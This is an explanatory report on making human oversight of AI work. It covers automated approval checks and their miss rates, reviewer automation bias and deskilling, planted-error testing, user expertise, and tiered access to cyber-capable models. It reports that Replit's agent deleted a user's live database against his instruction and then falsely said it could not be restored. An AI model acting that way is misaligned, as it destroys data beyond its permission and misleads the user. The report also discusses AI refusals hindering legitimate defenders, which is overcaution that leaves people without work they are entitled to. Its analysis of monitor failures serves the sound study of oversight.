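With action approval, the user decides whether each action is acceptable. In auto mode, Anthropic makes much of that decision in advance. It chooses which types of action skip the check, supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, and decides how to interpret the user's words. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete shared copies of a team's code. Anthropic also decides how many actions must be blocked before the user is brought back into the decision.

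The provider also chooses how to balance missed dangers against needless interruptions. The check has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Both stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. In a job of 300 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would needlessly block about 26, and both stages together about one. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A business handling medical records might well have preferred more interruptions and fewer misses.

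Most users will also keep the starting mode the provider set. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode later became the starting mode on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps on three paid plans.

Users can still switch modes, add their own rules and exceptions, and forbid particular actions outright. They can also specify which outside services the check should treat as trusted. By default, the check treats only the project the agent is working in as trusted. The design business would therefore have to add its own file storage, and should leave out any folder it shares with clients.

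## Making human review work, and testing that it does

The design business can leave routine approvals to an automated check because no law requires a person to give them. At the benefits office, a caseworker has to take a real part in each refusal unless a statute allows otherwise. The office plans to give her ten minutes for each one, the full file and the power to override the AI, but she may still miss its mistakes.

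### Why reviewers miss errors

One well-documented reason human review can fail is automation bias. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. He also reports that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, so an on-screen reminder may not be enough to prevent it.

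Checking a wrong answer can make people more confident in it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and let them research the questions online. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. In the benefits office, a caseworker who checks the label "undeclared income" against the bank statements will find the cash deposits, feel reassured, and perhaps never read the brother's letter.

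Attention also fades when errors are rare, as it did among the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. If two in every hundred of the AI's refusals are wrong, a caseworker who reads six an hour will see a wrong one about once every eight hours. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is rational for people to turn to other tasks when a system is usually right. People also learn to be careless when nothing bad happens for a while.

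Time pressure and missing information make the job even harder. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. A caseworker with ten minutes to review a forty-page file has the same amount of time per page. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had the model solution and the AI's marks, but they also wanted to know what the AI was good and bad at, how it had reached its marks, and what exactly their own job was. These findings are qualitative, so they don't show how many errors participants missed.

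Reviewers can also have an incentive to agree with the AI. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not justify changing it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London similarly says that agreeing with an AI may seem less risky to doctors than defending a decision to overrule it. Both are arguments about incentives, and neither is backed by measurements. But the benefits office has created this incentive by asking caseworkers for a one-line explanation when they override the AI and nothing when they agree. It could ask for one line in both cases, naming the document they based the decision on.

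### Does working with AI weaken skill?

Even an attentive reviewer needs skill to recognise a mistake, and she may lose that skill if the AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

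The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Patients in the second period had a lower median age and more of them were men,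 but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed, but there were few of them. Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

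| Examinations without AI | Before using AI | While using AI on other days | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | not measured | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who has grown used to waiting for a marker might also search less when the AI is off.

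The Norwegian result is only moderately reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The confidence interval is also consistent with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites another colonoscopy study as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that the study ran for three years, so added practice could hide a loss there too.

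The caseworkers would be in a similar position to the Polish doctors, since they would use the AI on most claims but have to work without it on some. The office should therefore measure their unaided accuracy before introducing the AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI weakens people's unaided work, a later trial will exaggerate the AI's benefit, because the people working without it will be worse than they were before they used it.

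### Rules that take review for granted

Green applies this kind of evidence to policy, surveying 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that they all let a government use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. If people cannot do so reliably, such a rule permits the algorithm without protecting the public. It also does harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to junior staff.

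Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required a written list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. Green objects that this gave judges contradictory advice, to value the score for its accuracy and to distrust it for its errors. He says that if the court didn't trust the tool, it should have kept it out of sentencing until someone had improved it.

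*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because sellers and commentators use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. The paper traces the phrase to remote-controlled machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. A system that recommends refusing a claim has no such loop. The paper advises asking anyone who mentions a human in the loop what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

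The demand for evidence is more useful than the objection to the metaphor, because an office can define "human in the loop" precisely and still not know whether its caseworkers catch any errors. Showing that reviewers have an effect isn't enough, because they can make decisions worse. In the earlier example trial, reviewers reduced the number of correct decisions from 900 to 890.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. He himself cites an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. Clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. But this objection doesn't undermine Green's main proposal, which would require a public body to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned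 oversight works, and win approval in a public review before using it. If the benefits office cannot show that its caseworkers catch wrongful refusals, it shouldn't offer their presence as a reason to trust the AI.

### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

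| Condition | In the benefits office | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she can change the outcome | Her decision to grant a claim takes effect without a manager's consent | She reports an error and the refusal goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access: she knows enough about the case, the system and her options | She has the whole file and a list of the AI's known weaknesses | She reads the brother's letter and doesn't see that it matters |
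| Self-control: she can direct her attention and act on her decision | She has breaks and a manageable caseload | She catches errors in the morning and misses similar ones at five o'clock |
| Fitting intentions: she wants to prevent harm | Her manager does not rank staff by claims closed | She has time to read the file but approves the refusal unread |

The last condition can fail even when nobody has bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also watch the AI for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A caseworker with a monthly target for closed claims faces a similar conflict whenever she considers phoning a claimant.

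The four conditions are more useful for finding out why review fails than for proving that it works. "Sufficient" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, so an office can't tell whether its caseworkers have it until it sees whether they reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues left the definition vague on purpose, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they don't say how much is enough for any job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise judges oversight by how much it reduces harm, including harm that the overseers' own interventions may cause, so both the reduction and the harm from interventions have to be measured.

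### Planting known errors

The office can measure them by adding test files with known answers to the caseworkers' ordinary queue:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Random audits and the earlier trial supply examples, such as an overlooked letter or weekly pay read as monthly pay. Obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are.
2. **Build the files.** Senior staff take closed claims whose right answers they have established, change the names and dates, and attach an AI recommendation. In 100 files the recommendation is wrong, with the sort of plausible summary the AI would write. In another 300 it is right.
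3. **Mix them in slowly.** Over five months, the office adds 20 wrong and 60 right files a month to the 1,500 refusals and unclear claims. If errors suddenly became common, the caseworkers would start to look harder than usual.
4. **Record what happens.** The office counts the errors caught and the right answers wrongly overturned, and notes the time per file, the pages each caseworker opened and the reason she gave.

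At ten minutes each, the 400 files take 67 hours, or about 13 hours a month.

Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of the 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 31% to 50%, so the office can be fairly sure that they miss at least half of such errors. It can't conclude much about individual caseworkers. If ten caseworkers see ten errors each, the interval for one who catches four is about 17% to 69%.

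Suppose also that they wrongly overturn 15 of the 300 right answers, or 5%. This sounds minor next to a catch rate of 40%, but there are many more right answers to overturn. If the AI is wrong on 10% of the 1,500 real claims, the reviewers correct 60 of its 150 errors and spoil about 68 of its 1,350 right answers, so the office would make fewer mistakes without them. In general, if reviewers catch a share c of the AI's errors and overturn a share w of its right answers, they improve the results only when the AI's error rate is above:

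w / (c + w)

Here that is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. At the extremes of both intervals, it could be as low as 6% or as high as 21%. If the office thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrong grant, and the caught errors are all wrongful refusals, it should double c, which lowers the figure to about 6%. An office should also repeat the test when its provider improves the AI. By this formula, reviewers who were useful when the AI was wrong on 15% of claims may do net harm once it is wrong on 5%, even if they work exactly as before.

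The other records help explain the misses. If a caseworker never opened the page with the evidence, she probably lacked time or motivation, or was misled by a summary. If she read the page and still agreed with the AI, she may need training. If she noted the error but approved the refusal anyway, the office should ask what she thought would happen if she overrode it. A catch rate that drops during each shift suggests that reviewers' attention is fading.

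The result applies only to the kinds of error the office planted. It also depends on the caseworkers not recognising the test files, so the office should ask them afterwards to guess which files were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the true catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

### Protecting claimants during the test

The office should never put a false recommendation on a live claim. The reviewers in this example miss 60% of planted errors, so planting 100 false refusals in live claims would leave about 60 households wrongly refused. Testing with closed claims avoids this, provided the software blocks every letter and payment from a test file. Someone other than the reviewers should hold the list of test files and check the outgoing post against it every day.

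Closed claims still contain real people's bank statements and family letters. The office needs a lawful basis for reusing them, and should remove whatever the test doesn't require. It should also pay for the extra 13 hours a month that staff spend reading invented cases, because otherwise real claimants will wait longer.

When a test goes badly, the office should also look for the same errors in real cases. If caseworkers miss most planted errors involving family loans, some real claimants have probably lost benefits through the same kind of error. The office should hold new refusals involving family loans until a senior caseworker has read them, and reopen past ones without waiting for appeals.

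To protect caseworkers, the office should also tell them that it runs such tests, though not which files are involved, and that nobody will be disciplined over the results. A caseworker who fears punishment for missing an error can protect herself by overturning anything doubtful, which raises her catch rate but makes the office's decisions worse.

### Why the override rate shows little

Many organisations already count overrides because the number is easy to collect, but good and poor review can produce the same override rate. Suppose two offices each review 1,500 claims and override the AI on 2% of them. One office could have a very accurate AI and excellent reviewers, while the other has a poor AI and reviewers who overturn a few claims more or less at random.

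| | Accurate AI, attentive reviewers | Poor AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 30 | 180 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Right overrides | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 | 26 |
| Errors left after review | 0 | 202 |

A higher override rate would not show that review works. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention, and that this discretion frequently worked against Black defendants. He also notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. If an office responded by setting a target for overrides, it would be telling its caseworkers to disagree with correct recommendations.

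### Comparing the remedies

**Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer** has some experimental support. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before their final decision partly countered the AI's influence, although the participants liked the system less. But the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies also answered first, and in most of the studies they still did worse than the AI alone. Answering first may protect people from the AI's mistakes but also make them less willing to correct their own. It also takes the caseworker as long as deciding the claim herself, so the office might reserve it for refusals where an error would make someone lose her home.

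**Showing people evidence instead of a verdict** has had mixed results. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but had no overall advantage. That could still suit an office that cares most about avoiding wrongful refusals. Green cites studies in which explanations of a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong, so the caseworker should see the arguments for granting the claim as well as those for refusing it. Sterz and colleagues also describe systems that offer a short set of answers with a known probability of including the right one. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set made more accurate decisions. A set like this might help the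 caseworker decide whether the brother's cash is a gift, a loan or wages.

**Rotating reviewers.** Shorter sessions should help if attention fades over long ones, but the decline among Anthropic's testers doesn't show that a break or a change of task restores it. The office could easily test this by moving caseworkers from reviewing to phoning claimants every hour or so and checking whether the catch rate stops falling during the shift.

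**Smaller caseloads.** More time per claim should help when caseworkers don't read the page, and complaints in Faas and colleagues' workshops suggest the same. It will help less when they read the page and believe the AI anyway. Going from ten to twenty minutes a claim would take the office another 250 hours a month, so it should test the change on half its staff first. The test needs to include enough planted errors to give a clear result. If staff caught 40 of 100 planted errors with ten minutes and 50 of 100 with twenty, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 24. With 400 planted errors in each group, the same rates would give a gain of between 3 and 17 points.

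**Practice without the AI.** Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are clearly worthwhile. The evidence for scheduled periods without AI is weaker, because the Polish doctors worked without it in nearly half of their examinations after the tool arrived (648 of 1,382). If the fall in their detection rate was a real loss of skill, working without the AI that often did not prevent it.

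The doctors may have lacked prompt feedback on what they had missed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. The office could show caseworkers the right answers to the ordinary claims they decide without the AI. It could also use each batch of planted errors for training after counting the results.

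## Opening a tool to users with different levels of skill

The benefits office can train its caseworkers, plant errors in their queue and help those who miss them, but it can't do this with the public. Suppose it puts its AI on a website where people can check whether they qualify before they apply. The café worker enters her wages and her brother's monthly cash, and the AI tells her that she is over the limit. A caseworker would know to ask what the cash was for. The café worker may not know that it matters, so she closes the page and never applies. Because she didn't apply, she has no refusal to appeal, and the office doesn't count the case as an error.

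A company that sells an AI agent for home computers knows little about its users. The person approving a deletion may manage servers for a living or may never have made a backup, and in either case nobody supervises them.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. It attributed to users about 70% of planning decisions (such as what to build) and 20% of execution decisions (such as which commands to run), the shares given earlier. These shares don't measure whether users understood the decisions they made.

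The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating reflects expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong.

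A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad type of occupation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
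| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. "Abandoned" means that the session failed and nobody wrote any code, which is a poor result for the user but leaves no faulty code behind.

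Having a coding job mattered much less than expertise. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%. The comparison with the expertise gap is rough because Anthropic adjusted only the expertise figures for the kind of work. Still, it suggests a provider would learn more by asking users what they know about the task than by asking their job title.

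The agent also took more actions for users with more expertise, typically about five per prompt for a novice and twelve for an expert. After Anthropic controlled for the task, month, occupation and model, each step up the expertise scale went with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more over four steps. Most of the difference therefore came from other factors, such as experts bringing different work.

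### What the transcripts can't show

A model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings may not be independent. If the agent misunderstands a request and has to keep correcting the user, the session looks less successful and the user looks less expert. People who know a field may also run more tests, which gives the model more evidence of success. Similarly, managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because they are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

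Unnoticed errors probably bias the results the other way. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program to work out sales tax and gets one that rounds every sale wrongly. She sees plausible totals, thanks the agent and leaves. The study may count this session as a success, because it treats her satisfaction as evidence of success and she made no complaint to count against it. Anthropic could not see what happened after a session ended, so the study may understate how badly novices do on work where mistakes are hard to spot.

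### Do non-experts notice mistakes?

The earlier experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Yan are discouraging. People missed many problems when checking GPT-4's answers in the first and when approving an agent's actions in the second, even in tasks they could understand without specialist training.

People who ask an AI system for medical advice also have to know what to tell it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out details the model needed. They also overlooked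 its correct suggestions because they couldn't tell them from the others. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these problems. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people to write security-related programs. Those with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The sample was small and the assistant is long out of date. But these people could program, and someone who can't read code is even less likely to see what is wrong with it.

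In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor without a programming background, lost data this way. He was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without his permission. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with the restore function. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects users who don't know they need the separation.

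A programmer would probably have set up that separation before starting. Lemkin had to rely on an instruction that the agent did not follow and then on the agent's own account of the damage. A tool for the public should therefore tell users what has changed and whether they can undo it, based on a backup system or database log that works independently of the agent.

### Protecting users who can't judge the output

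Designers can protect inexperienced users in several ways, and each way expects something different of them.

| Design choice | What the user must be able to do | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious defaults | Nothing, except leave them on | When they interrupt so often that users switch them off |
| Plain-language previews | Recognise an unwanted effect | When the effect itself needs expertise to judge |
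| Reversible actions | Notice the mistake before the backup expires | Payments, messages and other actions that leave the computer |
| Autonomy unlocked by skill | Show that they can catch errors in that kind of task | Rare jobs, where nobody has had much practice |
| Referral to an expert | Wait, and perhaps pay | Urgent or very common problems |
| Access by identity or purpose | Prove who they are and what the work is for | Honest mistakes |

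Defaults matter most to beginners, who are least likely to know that a setting exists, but a default protects only the users who keep it. By Anthropic's count in 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A provider might therefore do better to interrupt beginners rarely and enforce a few firm limits than to ask about everything. The move to automated approval by default is a partial step in this direction, because it stops asking people to judge commands they can't read, but it also leaves them depending on a check they can't evaluate.

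Prompts that describe effects instead of commands help a beginner only if he can judge the effect. A retired teacher who asks the agent to free up space on his laptop can judge "delete 9,400 family photos from 2009 to 2023; there is no other copy". If the agent asks to change a firewall setting to "let other computers connect to yours", he can understand the words but can't tell whether the change is dangerous in his case, so the agent should leave the setting alone or refer the decision to someone else.

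Being able to undo an agent's actions suits beginners because they can recognise a loss more easily than predict one. The teacher may not understand what the agent is about to do, but he will know his photos are gone when he looks for them. That may not be until Christmas, so a 30-day recovery period that is long enough for a business may be too short at home. The provider could keep deleted personal files for a year by default. It could also have the agent show him the deleted files when he next opens the folder.

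### Letting users earn more autonomy

A tool could start everyone with tight limits and relax them as users show skill. Time spent using the tool is a poor measure of skill, because the February 2026 autonomy study found that people approve more automatically as they gain experience, whether or not they get better at spotting mistakes.

A better method is to test the user on planted errors, as the benefits office does with its caseworkers. The tool might show ten proposed changes to a copy of a spreadsheet, some of them wrong, and ask which to accept. Even ten errors would give only a rough estimate of one person's skill, since someone who catches nine could have a true catch rate from about 60% to 98%. If the user passes, the tool could relax the limits on actions that the user can undo, but it would need more evidence before it removed a check on large payments.

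The permission should also apply only to the kind of task in the test. The accountant in Anthropic's example has earned more freedom over bookkeeping rules, but she may know nothing about moving a database. Giving her whole account "expert" status would relax the limits even in areas where she can't catch mistakes.

A provider could instead let a model infer skill from how the user writes, much as Anthropic's researchers did. That would spare users the test, but it is a risky way to set permissions. Someone working in a second language may give vague instructions about a subject she knows well, and a confident person may give precise instructions that are wrong. A wrong rating slightly distorts a study's averages, but in a live product it can remove a safeguard from someone who needs it. Users should at least be able to see the rating and ask for tighter limits.

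Tests can also exclude capable people. A timed test would measure reading speed as well as judgement and put some disabled users at a disadvantage. The provider should leave out the timer unless the real task is timed, and let people repeat the test with new examples.

### Sending a beginner to an expert

Referral works like the benefits office's deferral rule, except that the case goes to someone outside the user's home. If a tax calculation depends on whether a payment counts as income, the agent can stop and send the user to an accountant with the documents and the two possible answers.

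Referrals are hard to provide when a tool has many users. If a million people each needed one ten-minute referral a month, the work would take about 167,000 hours a month, or nearly 1,400 full-time reviewers at the benefits office's 120 hours each. A provider that charged for referrals would exclude people who can't pay, and one that offered them free would want to make very few. It could save them for irreversible actions that the user has said she doesn't understand, and refuse those actions when no expert is available.

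Public bodies are better placed because they already employ the experts. The benefits website could offer a phone call to anyone whose answer depends on an unclear item, such as the brother's cash, and avoid giving a firm "no" in those cases. It could also extend its random audits to people who stopped after a discouraging answer, if they agree to a call.

### The duty to support AI literacy

The AI Act aims to improve understanding of AI directly, but only among some people. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems and recognise their risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, replaced this requirement with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy".

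These measures must take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and of where and on whom they will use the system. Organisations must make an effort but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, a binding duty that the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls an "obligation of means". The Council had wanted a purely voluntary provision, and the Parliament a more prescriptive one. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller organisations as one reason for the change. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), describes the outcome as a relaxation. The new duty already applies to the benefits office, unlike the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

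The duty covers staff and others who operate or use the system on the organisation's behalf. The office therefore has this duty towards its caseworkers and any agency workers who process claims, but not towards the café worker, who uses the website for herself. Home users still have none of a deployer's duties, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The owner of the design business is a deployer because she uses the agent for work, but if she works alone, she has no staff to train.

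So the law requires the least for the people who have the least support. This is partly sensible, because nobody could train every member of the public before they open an app. The Commission and the member states must help organisations meet the duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples, but this help reaches home users only indirectly. The tool's design therefore has to give the public most of the help that staff get from training.

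Even for staff, attending a course is weak evidence of skill. The office could run its planted-error test before and after the training, and change the course if caseworkers catch no more errors afterward.

### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

Defaults and training protect users from the system's mistakes. When a system could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the provider also has to protect other people from the user, and a more skilled user can do more harm. In 2026 the two leading American developers both responded by placing fewer restrictions on people they had vetted than on the public.

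Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which will look for weaknesses in software but not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Its safeguards send that work to less powerful models. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for professionals in cybersecurity or the life sciences, who are approved through a separate verification programme for each field. At launch in September, only certain US organisations could use it.

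OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra, released the same week, in a similar way. The public version can review and patch code but refuses more advanced requests such as demonstration exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got the full cyber features first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a stricter tier, in which the model refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

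OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company vets users of its earlier models. OpenAI checks their identity, limits use to approved purposes, monitors accounts and requires legal attestations. Individuals must also log in with a physical security key. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the filters around the general model, and the higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives access to models trained for security work.

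OpenAI measured how often each set-up completed advanced requests, such as ones to bypass a login. The general model completed 1.5% of them with the public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model completed 95.0%. Blue access made almost no difference because the general model itself still refused the requests. The test is OpenAI's own and measures whether a model completes a request, not how well, but it shows that vetted users can get very different levels of help depending on their tier.

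None of these checks tests whether the applicant can tell when the agent is making a mistake. OpenAI accepts that looser safeguards carry risks from the model's own behaviour as well as from misuse, and strongly encourages Daybreak customers to keep automated review of risky actions switched on. An approved tester still needs firm limits and a safe way to stop the agent, perhaps more than a home user does, because the tester's agent can do more damage.

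### Who gains and who is left out

The argument for restricting these features is strong because Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. One malicious user could therefore harm thousands of people who never chose to use Astra, and the provider could not undo the damage.

But restriction also hurts defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. In The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. As those downloadable models improve, refusals do less to hinder attackers but hinder defenders just as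 much.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and 1% of them are malicious. A check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones stops 90 attackers and excludes 1,980 legitimate users, or 22 for each attacker stopped. That could be justified if an attacker might shut down a hospital, but not if most of the 90 could do the same harm with another model. The check may also deter some legitimate users from applying, such as independent researchers with no employer to name, and the 1,980 doesn't include them.

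Security agencies have made good use of access to AI models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency found four weaknesses in software used by EU institutions, all since fixed. In a joint European review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, the software's maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI is a supplier and selected these successes, and the organisations involved are experts who check the output. The evidence supports giving access to more defenders, but not to everyone.

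Developers can choose how widely to release a tool. In 2026, OpenAI opened an earlier cyber model to thousands of verified defenders just after Anthropic had limited its more powerful Mythos model to 11 organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. A short list of users is easier to monitor, but it gives a few large organisations an advantage and makes small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers wait. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. This helps people who lack money or skill, but not those OpenAI turns down.

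Restricting access also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides who gets it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and that it declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra's cyber features. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in whom it approves, and outsiders can't check its choices. Governments have power over access too. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US government, according to the technology site tbreak (2026), and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

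Outside scrutiny also depends on access. Ji and colleagues could test Claude Code's automated check because it was available to them. Researchers can study Fable 5.1 in the same way, and because it is the same model as Mythos 5.1, they will learn something about both. But they can't see how the model behaves with Mythos 5.1's looser safeguards unless Anthropic gives them access.

A provider can reduce these drawbacks by restricting only the dangerous feature and defining the restriction precisely. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards should interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's, partly because the public can now use the model to look for weaknesses in software. Providers should also publish their criteria, give reasons for refusing an applicant, and let someone outside the sales team hear appeals. They should reserve places for independent researchers,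 including critics.

Few features of an AI agent on a home computer would justify an identity check. If the agent deletes a retired teacher's photos, he needs a backup, and an identity check would not have prevented the loss. Sending 10,000 messages an hour to strangers is different, because it can harm people who never agreed to it. The provider could require proof of identity and purpose for that feature and leave everything else open to him.

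## Making human controls usable by disabled people

A backup protects the retired teacher's photos only if he can restore them. Suppose he has a hand tremor, and the restore button is a tiny icon next to the one that permanently empties the folder. When he tries to undo the agent's mistake, he could easily press the wrong icon and lose the photos.

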